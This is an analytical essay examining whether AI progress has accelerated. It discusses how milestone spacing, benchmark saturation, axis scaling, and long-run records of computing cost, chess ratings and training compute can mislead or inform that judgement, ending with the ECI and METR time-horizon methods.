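Even if everyone had agreed on a list of landmarks in advance and dated each one perfectly, the time between them could shrink without any change of pace, because the later landmarks might be closer together in capability. Premise 4, that shrinking gaps in time mean faster improvement, would then be false.

### Landmarks on a steady exponential

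METR's time horizon makes a good example because it measures the length of tasks, so its landmarks have known sizes. Suppose the horizon starts at one minute and doubles every seven months, without ever speeding up or slowing down. The time between two landmarks *L*₁ and *L*₂ is then

7 × log₂(*L*₂/*L*₁) months.

| Landmark | Multiple of the previous landmark | Doublings needed | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|---|
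| One minute | – | – | – |
| One hour | 60 | 5.9 | 41 |
| One working day (8 hours) | 8 | 3.0 | 21 |
| One working week (40 hours) | 5 | 2.3 | 16 |
| One working month (167 hours) | 4.2 | 2.1 | 14 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 12 | 3.6 | 25 |

Up to the working month, each gap is shorter than the one before, although the doubling time never changes. The gaps shrink because an hour has 60 minutes, a working day only eight hours, and a working week only five days. A year has 12 months, so the gap between the working month and the working year grows to 25 months, which would look like a slowdown.

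Landmarks can hide a change in pace just as easily. If the doubling time fell from seven months to four once models reached the working month, they would reach the working year 14 months later. That gap would be as long as the previous one, so a large acceleration would look like steady progress.

The same trend can produce evenly spaced or bunched landmarks, depending on which thresholds someone chooses. Landmarks at one, ten and a hundred minutes would be 23 months apart, because each is ten times the one before. Landmarks at one, two, three and four hours would be 7, 4 and 3 months apart.

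### Crossing the human range

Many AI landmarks are human levels of skill, such as beginner, professional and world champion. If these levels are close together compared with the distance machines have already covered, machines will pass them in quick succession even if they improve at a steady pace. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued for a similar view, that the distance from a "village idiot" to Einstein is tiny on the full scale of possible minds.

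AI Impacts' *The range of human intelligence* collects evidence that this range is wide. In one Putnam mathematics competition, a third of the entrants scored zero while someone scored 100. Machines have also taken decades to get from the bottom to the top of the human range in several games.

AI took about 49 years to cross the range of human performance in chess. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) counts from 1957, when a program may have played at a beginner's rating of about 800, though the source of that figure is unclear. The period ends in 2006, when the Swedish Chess Computer Association rated the program Rybka at 2902, higher than any human rating up to 2020. Grace's *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (2020) estimates more than 30 years for Go. AI Impacts estimates about 38 years for draughts in *Time for AI to cross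 the human range in English draughts* (2020) and about 21 for StarCraft in *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (2020).

| Task | Beginner level | Top human level | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draughts | About 1956 | 1994 | About 38 |
| Chess | 1957 | 2006 | About 49 |
| ImageNet | 2012 | 2015 | 3 |
| Go | Before 1987 | 2017 | More than 30 |
| StarCraft | About 1998 | Late 2010s | About 21 |

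ImageNet, a test of recognising what is in a photograph, is the exception. According to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), machines went from the level of untrained people to that of a trained person in only three years, after at least 14 years below both levels. But the trained person's score probably understates the best human performance. Nobody labels ImageNet photographs competitively, so the score comes from the better of two researchers who had practised on a few hundred images. Machines might have taken much longer to match a world champion of image labelling.

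Even a short distance can also take AI a long time to cross. Systems that diagnose diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, started just below expert level and took about ten years to reach it, according to AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in diabetic retinopathy*. Crossing times in the table don't fall steadily either, but it covers only five tasks, four of them games, which is too little evidence to rule out a steady fall.

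More recent crossings to expert level look much faster. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) finds that AI has repeatedly gone from well below expert level to expert level or above in one to two years. In late 2023, experts scored 65 percent on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, and the best model scored 39 percent. Models passed the experts within roughly a year.

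But the GPQA crossing is timed from when researchers wrote the test, when models could already answer some of the questions, while the chess crossing is timed from beginner-level play. Past crossings were also short when timed from a late start. IBM's Watson, for example, took only two or three years to get from the lower end of champion level at *Jeopardy!* to beating the best players in 2011.

Putting people and machines on one scale could let us separate distance from pace. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise* tries this by adding groups of people to a scale closely related to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), as if each group were an AI model.

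| Human level | Position on the scale | Distance from the previous level | When the best models reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average human | 0.55 | – | Late 2022 |
| Skilled generalist | 1.54 | 0.99 | Early 2024 |
| Domain expert | 2.54 | 1.00 | 2025 |
| Top performer | 4.53 | 1.99 | October 2027 (forecast) |

The forecast extends a straight line, so it assumes a steady pace. The wait for the top performer is still about twice as long as the earlier waits, because the distance is twice as great. Someone who saw only the dates would conclude that AI was slowing down.

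The positions are uncertain because most groups have only two to four test results. The researchers also left out eight of 38 benchmarks, mostly tests of common sense. With those included, average people ranked above domain experts, because average people had mainly taken tests that are easy for humans and hard for AI.

### Whether benchmarks fall faster

A popular version of the argument from shrinking gaps uses benchmarks as its landmarks. AI seems to master new tests sooner and sooner after their release. Jedlička (2026), in *Quo Vadis?*, calls the timeline of benchmarks an "indirect indicator of accelerating AI capabilities". Much of the idea's popularity comes from a chart that the company Contextual AI updated in *Plotting Progress in AI*.

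| Test | What it covers | Introduced | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST and Switchboard | Handwritten digits; conversational speech | 1990s | More than a decade to approach human scores |
| ImageNet contest | Photographs | 2010 | 5 years to reach a trained person's score |
| GLUE | Understanding of written language | 2018 | Saturated within a year |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | 2023 | About a year to pass experts |
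| ARC-AGI-2 | Unfamiliar visual puzzles | 2025 | Under 5% at release, still far below people at the end of 2025 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Research-level mathematics | 2025 | From about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months |

The decline has been uneven. Contextual AI notes that the curves became slightly less steep for a while after GLUE and its successor SuperGLUE, when researchers wrote much harder tests and began giving models few or no worked examples. Margondai and colleagues say that people kept a large lead over models on ARC-AGI-2 through 2025. On its successor, ARC-AGI-3, the best score in the ARC Prize Foundation's set-up for like-for-like comparisons rose from 0.5 percent in March 2026 to 62.7 percent in September.

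The FrontierMath result comes from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), which also reports that Epoch AI declared the tier saturated. Epoch AI corrected the test between the two results and cut it from 50 problems to 43, so the scores aren't strictly comparable. But a correction of that size couldn't explain a rise of more than 90 percentage points.

The end date of a benchmark is also less clear than the table suggests. AI systems matched a trained person's score on ImageNet in 2015, but scores kept rising. On a stricter version that allows only one guess, the best score reached 91 percent in 2021 and rose 0.1 percentage points in 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation*. ImageNet therefore lasted five years if we count to human level, or about 11 if we count to saturation.

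Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) define saturation more strictly in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. They call a benchmark saturated if its top models' scores are close to the highest seen so far and differ by no more than chance could explain. They measure this with an index, exp(−(gap/noise)²), where the gap is the difference between the best and fifth-best scores and the noise is the expected random error in that difference. The index runs from 0 to 1, with higher values meaning that the top models are harder to tell apart. They find that 29 of 60 language benchmarks are saturated.

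But the index depends heavily on how they estimate the noise. To stop very large tests from dominating, they treat a test with *n* questions as if it had only √*n*. Suppose the best model scores 90 percent on a test of 2,500 questions and the fifth-best scores 86 percent. With 50 effective questions, the index is 0.68, at the top of their "moderate" band, but with all 2,500 it is practically zero. When they checked the effect of using the full number of questions, fewer than one benchmark in five stayed in the same band, although the ranking of the benchmarks stayed similar.

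Even with perfect dates, several things could shorten the life of benchmarks while AI progress stays steady. One is that AI starts closer to human level on later tests. If AI improves steadily at reading and matches people in 2020, a reading test written in 2000 will last 20 years, one written in 2010 will last ten, and one written in 2018 will last two. Real tests cover different abilities, though, and test writers have also set a higher standard by comparing models with experts instead of ordinary people.

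The scaling of Contextual AI's chart adds to this effect. For each test, the chart sets the best result from the paper that introduced the test at −1 and the human score at 0, so every gap looks the same size. GPQA's gap was 26 points. If scores rose by ten points a year, that gap would close in 2.6 years, while an 80-point gap would take eight. GPQA's line on the chart would be about three times as steep, even though both scores rose at the same rate.

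Developers also train their models to do well on the tests. Margondai and colleagues cite evidence from SWE-bench, a benchmark of software bugs. Given only a description of a bug, models named the faulty file far more often for software in the benchmark than for other software, which suggests memorisation. Akhtar and colleagues found that private tests, which hide their answers, resisted saturation little better than public ones, but this is weak evidence because only four of their 60 benchmarks were private.

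There are also far more tests than there used to be. *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) collected 3,765 language and vision benchmarks and found that researchers created new language tests much faster from 2015 to 2018. With more tests, AI systems beat more of them each year even if progress is steady. The shortest time any test lasts before it is beaten will also usually be shorter among a thousand tests than among ten.

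Charts mostly show the tests on which scores moved. Only about half of the benchmarks that Ott and colleagues collected had results from three or more dates. They sorted the curves with enough data, 1,079 in all, by shape:

| Shape of the curve | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Steady growth | 460 | 43% |
| Quick rise, then a plateau | 378 | 35% |
| Long stall, then a burst | 241 | 22% |

A plateau doesn't always mean that AI has mastered a test, since researchers may have got stuck or lost interest. The sample excludes curves with fewer than five record-setting results or less than a year of data, and it was drawn from a database that contained only about a third of published records.

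A chart of only saturated tests will also show that recent ones lasted less time. On a chart made in 2026, a test from 2024 can appear only if it was saturated within two years, whereas a test from 2000 could have taken 26. The chart would also omit the 31 benchmarks that Akhtar and her co-authors did not find saturated. They found that older benchmarks are more often saturated, which we would expect at any pace of progress.

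FrontierMath Tier 4 is harder to explain away, because it was very difficult and models started near zero. The rise in scores shows that AI got much better at this kind of mathematics in 14 months. To call that acceleration, we would need to know how much AI had improved in the previous 14 months, and we can learn very little about that from a test on which the best model starts at 5 percent.

### Rescaling the vertical axis

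A chart of scores over time doesn't rely on landmarks, but its shape still depends on how far apart we place the scores. If a measure *y* = *f*(*t*) always rises over time, *f* has an inverse, and we can relabel each score *y* as *f*⁻¹(*y*), which is just *t*. The chart is then a straight line. If we square the new labels, the line curves upwards, and if we take their square roots, it flattens out. All three charts rank the models in the same order.

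The blog post *Performance Trends in AI* (srconstantin, 2017) is an example of this problem with ImageNet. It originally claimed that progress in image recognition was slowing down, but a correction now says that progress from 2010 to 2016 was roughly linear on a logarithmic scale of errors, apart from a jump in 2012. Three of the results that AI Impacts lists show the difference.

| Measure | 2010 | 2012 | 2015 | Pace, 2010–2012 | Pace, 2012–2015 |
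|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 71.8% | 84.7% | 95.5% | About 6.5 points a year | 3.6 points a year |
| Errors | 28.2% | 15.3% | 4.5% | Halved every 27 months | Halved every 20 months |

Progress slowed if we count correct answers but sped up if we look at how quickly errors halved. A company that pays people to correct the mistakes might reasonably prefer the second measure, but because of its costs rather than anything in the data.

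The same problem has led to a broader objection in 2026 that there is no good vertical axis for plotting AI capability. To say that progress has accelerated, we have to compare the sizes of two improvements, which requires a unit that represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. Test results can rank models without providing such a unit.

### Four scales and their units

A percentage score clearly describes performance on a test, but a one-point gain can matter much more in some parts of the scale than in others. For an autopilot, going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability may matter more than all earlier progress, while for a system that looks for new drugs, the first few successes may matter most. A curve of scores can also flatten just because the test is saturated.

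Elo ratings do better because a given lead implies the same odds of winning at every level, but we still have to choose a scale. If a program gains 200 points every five years, its rating rises in a straight line, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow exponentially, multiplying by about 3.2 each time. In chess, skill largely consists of winning, but a model that beats another on a coding test at odds of a thousand to one isn't necessarily a thousand times better at programming.

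The ECI is based on the assumption that a model with capability *C* has an expected score of 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))) on a benchmark of difficulty *D*, where *a* measures how sharply the benchmark separates models. If *a* is 1, a model that scores 27 percent is one unit below the benchmark's difficulty, one that scores 50 percent is level with it, and one that scores 88 percent is two units above it. The step from 50 to 88 percent therefore counts as twice the capability gain of the step from 27 to 50. That ratio depends on the assumed curve, and other S-shaped curves could fit the results about as well.

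Fitting a different reasonable curve would probably not change the overall rise in the ECI much. Benchmark design is a more serious problem, because researchers keep creating tests to separate the latest models. If newer tests measure exactly the skills newer models are good at, the index can rise faster even if broader ability is improving steadily.

Time horizons have a real unit and a real zero, but measuring capability on a logarithmic scale still seems more sensible than treating it as proportional to minutes. METR's figures put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 293 minutes and that of its successor, Opus 4.6, at 719. If capability were proportional to minutes, this single update would have added more than the whole history of AI before it, which hardly anyone believes. On a logarithmic scale, the update adds about 1.3 doublings. A logarithmic scale also makes sense if harder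 tasks take people exponentially longer, since each equal step in difficulty would then multiply the time required by the same factor.

People who use time horizons can reply that a change in the doubling time is meaningful even if we don't know how much each extra minute is worth. Suppose a model's value rises with some fixed power *k* of its horizon. If the horizon doubles every *d* months, the value doubles every *d*/*k* months, so halving *d* halves the value's doubling time whatever *k* is. If value instead rises with the logarithm of the horizon, halving *d* doubles the yearly gain in value. A shorter doubling time is an acceleration in both cases, although other relationships between horizon and value are possible.

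We can compare how fast two groups of models moved through the same range of scores without knowing how much progress each point represents. If freely downloadable models take eight months to cover a range that the leading models covered in 12 months, the downloadable models moved faster over that range. But the leading models cross each range only once, so we can't use this method to compare their present pace with their past pace.

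Money is also a meaningful measure in its own right, because what customers will pay for a better model shows what it is worth to them. But spending also depends on competition, prices and how quickly people adopt new products, so its growth can speed up even when technical progress doesn't.

A sudden change of pace is easier to defend than a gradual one, because a smooth rescaling can straighten a gentle curve but not a sharp bend. Removing the bend would require a scale whose units change size at exactly that level of ability. This can happen if one set of test tasks gives way to another there. METR's measure, for example, joins a set of very short software tasks to a separate set of longer ones. It therefore helps to check whether the tests changed at the same point as the bend.

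## Measures that span decades: computing cost, chess ratings and training compute

Researchers have traced the cost of a calculation back to 1850, and the strength of chess programs and the computation used to train AI systems back to the 1950s. Together, these records cover the dates of ENIAC and Deep Blue, so they can show whether the pace changed then. The cost of computing began to fall much faster around the time of ENIAC, but chess ratings show nothing unusual in 1997, the year Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov.

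### What a calculation costs

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus estimated the cost of computation from 1850 to 2006. He measured clerks, adding machines and computers on one scale, with calculation by hand given a value of one. Anyone who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply two in 80 seconds has roughly one unit of computing power.

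Nearly all commercial machines before the Second World War could only add, so Nordhaus compared their addition times and assumed that they multiplied by adding repeatedly. One of his links between old and new machines is a formula by the roboticist Hans Moravec:

power = (6 + log₂(memory) + word length/2) / ((7 × addition time + multiplication time)/8).

The basic formula for computing power divides the amount of information handled in one operation by the average time per operation, counting seven additions for every multiplication. For computers built between World War II and about 1975, Nordhaus used a fuller formula that includes the time spent on input and output. For later ones, he used standard test programs. He then compared each machine's power with the cost of owning and running it.

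Progress before electronics was slow. In a 1909 test by the manufacturer Burroughs, a clerk worked six times as fast with an adding machine as by hand. In Tokyo in 1946, the year the public first saw ENIAC, an abacus champion won four of five contests against the US Army's most expert electric calculator operator in Japan.

The table gives Nordhaus's estimates of how fast the cost of computing fell, adjusted for inflation. His rates are logarithmic, so a decline of 69 percent a year means the cost halves every year.

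| Period | Decline per year | Time for the cost to halve |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | About 115 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 18 months |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 20 months |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 23 months |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 39 months |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 11 months |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 14 months |

A statistical test put the most likely date of the break at 1944, although the data don't clearly distinguish it from nearby years. This is by far the best evidence that the pace of anything changed at one of the three landmarks.

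Nordhaus's switch from addition times to broader measures in about 1944 could have created the break by itself, but addition speed alone grew at nearly the same rate as his index between 1900 and 1978. He also had a colleague run a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on an ordinary Dell computer. By Moravec's formula, the results made the computer 470 billion times as powerful as a person, compared with 410 billion by the index. If joining the measures had seriously distorted the index, those figures should be much further apart.

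The early data are also poor. Nordhaus found only 12 technologies from before 1940 with figures he considered reasonably reliable, and estimates for early machines differ by up to a factor of three. But an error of that size, spread over a century, changes the yearly rate by only about one percentage point. The pre-war rate also depends on the method. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2001), an earlier version of the study, put the gain in efficiency at perhaps tenfold in the century before the war, or about 2 percent a year. All of these figures are far below 45 percent.

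So the amount of computing a dollar could buy did start doubling faster around the time of ENIAC. But the argument from shrinking gaps requires a faster pace after Deep Blue than before it. The second acceleration in the table began in about 1985, 12 years before Deep Blue, and the cost fell somewhat more slowly after 1995. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, extended the record to newer chips and cloud computing. They found that the cost kept falling rapidly but that the decline has slowed since the mid-2010s, so ChatGPT arrived during a slowdown in this measure.

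The cost of computation is also only part of the cost of a computer. In late 2005 a Dell desktop cost $809, including $218 for the processor. The rest paid for things like the hard drive, the case and the software, whose prices probably fell more slowly. The US government's price index for personal computers fell by 29 percent a year between 1990 and 2004, about half as fast as Nordhaus's price of computing power over a similar period. However, Nordhaus thinks his index understates progress because it leaves out everything that nobody could have computed at any price in 1900.

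### Chess ratings before and after 1997

The longest consistent record of computer chess comes from the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against each other under tournament conditions and published ratings from 1984 to 2023. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* analyses the top-rated program at the end of each year. Our World in Data's *Highest chess rating ever achieved by computers* (2024) draws mainly on the same ratings, so the two charts are not independent evidence.

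| Period | Top rating at start and end | Points per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1990 | 1631 to 2138 | 85 |
| 1990–1997 | 2138 to 2418 | 40 |
| 1997–2007 | 2418 to 2935 | 52 |
| 2007–2008 | 2935 to 3238 | 303 |
| 2008–2013 | 3238 to 3241 | 1 |
| 2013–2020 | 3241 to 3573 | 47 |
| 2020–2023 | 3573 to 3586 | 4 |

The top computer chess rating rose by an average of 54 points a year from 1984 to 2020. AI Impacts looked for jumps above the past trend between 1984 and 2018 and found none as large as ten years of progress. The largest, in 2008, was equal to four years of progress.

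The top rating rose by 81 points in 1997, which doesn't stand out next to the 134-point rise in 1999. Deep Blue was never on the list, which covered programs on ordinary computers. Its score against Kasparov implies a rating of roughly 2860, about 440 points above the list's leader. Programs on the list didn't pass that level until 2006, when one of them beat Kramnik while running on a desktop computer.

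Deep Blue was therefore about nine years ahead of what people could run at home, but special-purpose chess machines had long been far ahead. In 1983 Belle earned the master title, which requires a rating of about 2200, while the best home machine a year later was rated 1631. If these rough figures are right, the lead of special-purpose machines was no bigger in 1997 than in the early 1980s. Deep Blue reached the champion's level in May 1997 because steady progress had brought that level within reach and IBM was willing to pay for the hardware.

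Ratings from before 1984 are much less certain. ICGA, which runs the World Computer Chess Championship, estimates that the best programs were rated about 1600 in 1974 and about 3600 half a century later. Combined with AI Impacts' doubtful figure of 800 for 1957, these estimates imply gains of 47 points a year up to 1974 and 40 a year since. The 1974 figure is not directly comparable with the Swedish list, because the 1974 programs ran on large computers and the list's 1984 leader was a home chess machine with a four-megahertz chip. Joining the two would suggest that chess programs barely improved in that decade.

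### Why computer ratings drift away from human ones

Only differences between Elo ratings matter, so adding 500 points to everyone's rating would change no prediction. Ratings for programs and people are comparable only if enough games connect the two groups. The Swedish association used games against people to set the level of its list in 2000, and its later ratings depend on games between programs.

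Each chess rating list has its own zero, so lists maintained by different groups, or for different forms of the game, can give the same program different ratings. *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* (Banks, 2026) gives Stockfish 18, one of the strongest chess programs, 4093 points on a list for games with shuffled starting positions and 3829 on a list for a different set of starting positions. This doesn't mean the program is 264 points better at one variant.

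Pohl (2026), in *Stefan Pohl Computer Chess*, fixes Stockfish 19's rating at 3905. He says that no human or "realistic" rating exists for superhuman programs, and he calls his unit "Celo", for computer Elo, to avoid confusion.

More matches against people would not help much. In 100 games, a person should score about 1.7 points against a program rated 700 points higher and about 0.3 against one rated 1,000 points higher. Telling the two programs apart would take hundreds of games.

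This also makes round numbers on the scale hard to interpret. ChessBase's *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?* discusses Frederic Friedel's view that neither people nor programs will ever exceed a rating of about 4000. Sixteen programs are above 4000 on one of Banks's lists, but that doesn't refute Friedel, because whoever runs a list could lower all its ratings by 300 points.

Gains within a single rating list are still informative, but they are harder to interpret among the strongest programs. If these programs make so few mistakes that most games are drawn, their ratings will bunch together even if some are better at chess. The flat stretch after 2020 may reflect a slowdown in chess programming or a limit of the rating scale.

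### Hardware and software

The 2008 jump occurred both because the association moved some programs to a faster computer and because a new version of Rybka took the lead. The average program gained 120 points at that time, which is a rough estimate of the new hardware's effect. Most of the remaining 180 points or so came from Rybka, which also leapt ahead on other lists whose hardware hadn't changed.

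Between such moves, the list's leaders ran on the same processor for years at a time, which makes it simple to isolate the effect of software.

| Processor | Years | Gain in top rating | Points per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athlon, 1.2 GHz | 2001–2007 | 226 | 38 |
| Intel Q6600, 2.4 GHz | 2008–2016 | 128 | 16 |
| AMD 1800X, 3.6 GHz | 2017–2021 | 172 | 43 |

Better software alone thus added between 16 and 43 points a year. Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, reached a similar conclusion from several sets of ratings. She found that chess programs gained about 50 points a year over four decades and that hardware accounted for around half of the gain, though her estimates of the split were very noisy.

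The blog post *benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* later compared a version of Stockfish from 2013 with one from 2021. Good desktop processors became eight times as fast over that period. The old program needed about 32 times as much computation to play as well as the new one, so better software contributed more than faster hardware. Running the old program eight times faster raised its rating by 189 points, or 30 to 50 percent of the total improvement, depending on how the gap between the two versions is measured.

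Grace also looked at Go, physics simulations and other problems. In the areas she studied, better algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as better hardware. She warns that people tend to write about algorithms that have improved unusually fast. In competitions to solve a standard type of logic puzzle, programs improved by 5 to 15 percent a year. Surveys whose test problems were chosen afterwards showed much faster progress. Milestone lists have the same kind of selection bias. To reduce it, Grace recommends relying on problems that someone singled out early.

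Steady chess progress also required hardware that improved exponentially. Grace points out that each doubling of a program's speed adds a roughly constant number of rating points. If processors had gained the same number of operations per second every year instead of the same percentage, hardware would have added fewer and fewer rating points each year.

### Training compute and the break around 2010

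Training compute is an input to AI, not a measure of what AI can do, but its growth seems to have changed pace sharply. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) estimated the training compute of 123 "milestone" systems and fitted straight lines to the estimates on a logarithmic scale.

| Period | Systems | Doubling time | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
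| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 months | 16 to 31 months |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 months | 16 to 25 months |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 months | 5 to 6 months |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 months | 5 to 7 months |

The older rate roughly follows Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Sevilla and colleagues say it isn't clear when the new period began. The results are almost the same whether it starts in 2010 or in 2012, the year of AlexNet.

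Their list is also a list of milestones, so hindsight could have influenced which systems are on it. It has one system for every three years before 2010 and about eight per year afterwards. Having more recent systems doesn't by itself make the trend line steeper, but the line would be too steep if older systems made the list for their ideas and recent ones for their size.

That could bend the line a little but could hardly create the break. At the old doubling time, training compute would have grown about a hundredfold between 2010 and 2022, but the fitted line rises about 60-million-fold. Selection would have to explain the difference, a factor of more than half a million.

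The choice of systems matters much more for what happened after the break. Sevilla and colleagues report that Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez, using 15 systems, found that training compute doubled every 3.4 months between 2012 and 2018. Alex Lyzhov then added seven later models and concluded that growth had stalled, with a doubling time of more than two years. He noted that GPT-3, the most compute-intensive model of 2020, used only 1.5 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had in 2017.

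Sevilla and colleagues explain the contradiction by separating out a group of very large systems, starting with AlphaGo in late 2015. These used about a hundred times as much compute as systems on the ordinary trend, and their compute then doubled every ten months. But the researchers first assigned systems to the group by intuition and found a statistical threshold to justify it afterwards. They aren't confident in the distinction, and the group has fewer than 20 members. Among only the systems that set a new record, compute grew equally fast before and after September 2015.

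Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that training compute for leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate it doubles every five to six months, so the pace had not changed again. Growth since then is harder to measure because the companies behind the leading closed models of 2026 don't publish their training compute. Outsiders have to infer it from clues such as spending and the size of data centres.

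### More progress or more effort

Cheaper computing can explain only part of the growth in training compute after 2010. If the cost of computation had kept halving every 14 months, as it did between 1995 and 2006, it would have fallen by a factor of about 1,500 in 12 years, while training compute grew by a factor of about 60 million. The remaining factor of 40,000 must have come mostly from bigger budgets. That factor would be larger if the cost of computation fell more slowly, as Coyle and Hampton found for the later years.

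AI progress could therefore have sped up just because training compute grew faster. Suppose that every doubling of training compute improves AI by the same amount. If the doubling time falls from 21.3 months to 5.7, AI improves 3.7 times as fast per year, but progress per doubling stays the same. Both measures are correct, but they would lead people to expect different rates of progress once budgets stop growing.

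*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb, centers on this distinction. It treats a technology's growth rate as the number of researchers multiplied by research productivity, the growth each researcher contributes. Moore's law is its best-known example. Chip density kept doubling at about the same pace for decades, but sustaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s, so each researcher was contributing less than one eighteenth as much.

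A steady trend can thus hide a large fall in research productivity, and a faster trend doesn't show that research has become easier. The fall in each researcher's contribution may be partly a matter of definition, because discoveries that each add the same absolute amount to a growing total add a shrinking percentage. However it is measured, the chip industry had to keep hiring more researchers to maintain the same doubling time.

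The comparison is hard to make for AI before 2010. Grace notes that outputs are usually easier to measure than inputs, since nobody knows how many hours went into even a chess program with a single author. For AI as a whole, inputs are easier to measure, because Sevilla and colleagues trace training compute back to 1952 and no test of general ability goes back nearly that far. The break in inputs is therefore well established, but a matching break in AI's abilities around 2010 is plausible but has not been measured.

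### How often long trends break

Two clear breaks, one in the 1940s and one around 2010, may seem like a lot. To find out how common sudden progress is in the history of technology, AI Impacts (2015, last updated in 2021) collected cases and reports on 38 measures, ranging from the height of buildings to the temperature at which materials become superconducting.

The researchers extended each past trend as a straight line or an exponential and looked for events that moved progress at least ten years ahead of it. They called a jump large if it equaled at least a century of progress at the earlier rate, and robust if it clearly lay outside any plausible continuation of the trend. Ten events caused large, robust jumps, and 53 caused smaller or less certain ones. The ten include the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic in 1919 and the first nuclear weapons in 1945.

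Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 percent, had at least one large, robust jump. But the researchers had looked for trends likely to contain jumps and had offered rewards for suggestions, so they treat the result as a loose upper bound. Grace (2020) calculates that each trend had about 0.001 such jumps per year. At that rate, any given trend would have about a 7 percent chance of such a jump in the 76 years between ENIAC and ChatGPT.

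A trend can jump ahead and then continue at its old pace, so a jump isn't necessarily an acceleration. The argument from shrinking gaps is closer to a claim about changes of pace, which turned out to be fairly common. Grace counted 15 trends with a relatively sharp change in their rate of progress, though she describes this as a quick observation. After the printing press, for example, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. In 14 of the 15 trends, a change of pace coincided with a jump. Training compute would be an exception, since Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump when its growth sped up.

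Some jumps came from gradual progress that reached a threshold. Aeroplanes gained speed and range each year, but they couldn't break the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. By then they were about four times as fast as the fastest liners. Deep Blue's victory also depended on reaching a threshold, which is why it looks much more sudden than the rise in chess ratings.

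Whether a trend broke can also depend on the curve one expects it to follow. The steamship *Great Eastern* of 1858 weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, which put it roughly 400 years ahead of an exponential trend based on British warships. But the size of those warships also fits a hyperbola that reaches infinity in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing along the hyperbola, and by many measures nobody built one bigger than the *Great Eastern* for about 40 years.

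Neither AI trend in the collection, chess ratings or image recognition, had a jump equal to ten years of progress. AlexNet was only a few years ahead of earlier results in the ImageNet contest, which went back just two years. The robust jumps also did not become more frequent over the 20th century, as seven of the nine since 1900 had happened by 1960.

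## Whether the pace rose in 2024

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) and METR's time horizon come closest to measuring what language models can do. Both have risen faster since some point in 2024, and the ECI's yearly gain roughly doubled. Both cover only a few years. Chess ratings and computing costs go back decades, but they don't measure language models' abilities.

### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

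The index puts AI models on one scale, even if they never took the same test, using the method from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025). The method assigns each model a capability value, and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope. The slope is how sharply the benchmark separates models. The S-shaped formula given earlier converts these values into a model's expected score on a benchmark.

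Suppose two tests both have a slope of 1, and the easier one has a difficulty of 0. A model that scores 73 percent on the easier test has a capability of 1. If the same model scores 27 percent on the harder test, that test has a difficulty of 2. A second model that scores 73 percent on the harder test then has a capability of 3. We would expect this second model to score 95 percent on the easier test, which it never took.

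Real scores never fit together this neatly, so Ho and colleagues had a computer search for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that came closest to reproducing 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. They left out models with three or fewer results because those models do little to link the benchmarks. The scores don't determine where the scale starts, because adding 1 to every capability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged. They don't determine the size of the unit either. Ho and colleagues set both by giving WinoGrande, a common-sense test, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI rescales the results for its index so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

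This calculation doesn't use release dates, so the method doesn't build in a trend. It assumes that one number can describe a model, which is only roughly true. Claude models do better than the method predicts on a test of fixing software bugs and worse on one that involves images.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR set out its measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). It first timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks, from very short software jobs to research problems that take about eight hours. Each AI model then attempts each task around eight times, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*. From the results, METR fits a curve for the model:

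*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*).

Here *p* is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* minutes, *h* is its 50 percent time horizon, and *β* measures how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is one hour and *β* is 1, the model completes 80 percent of 15-minute tasks, 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 20 percent of four-hour tasks. Its 80 percent horizon is therefore 15 minutes.

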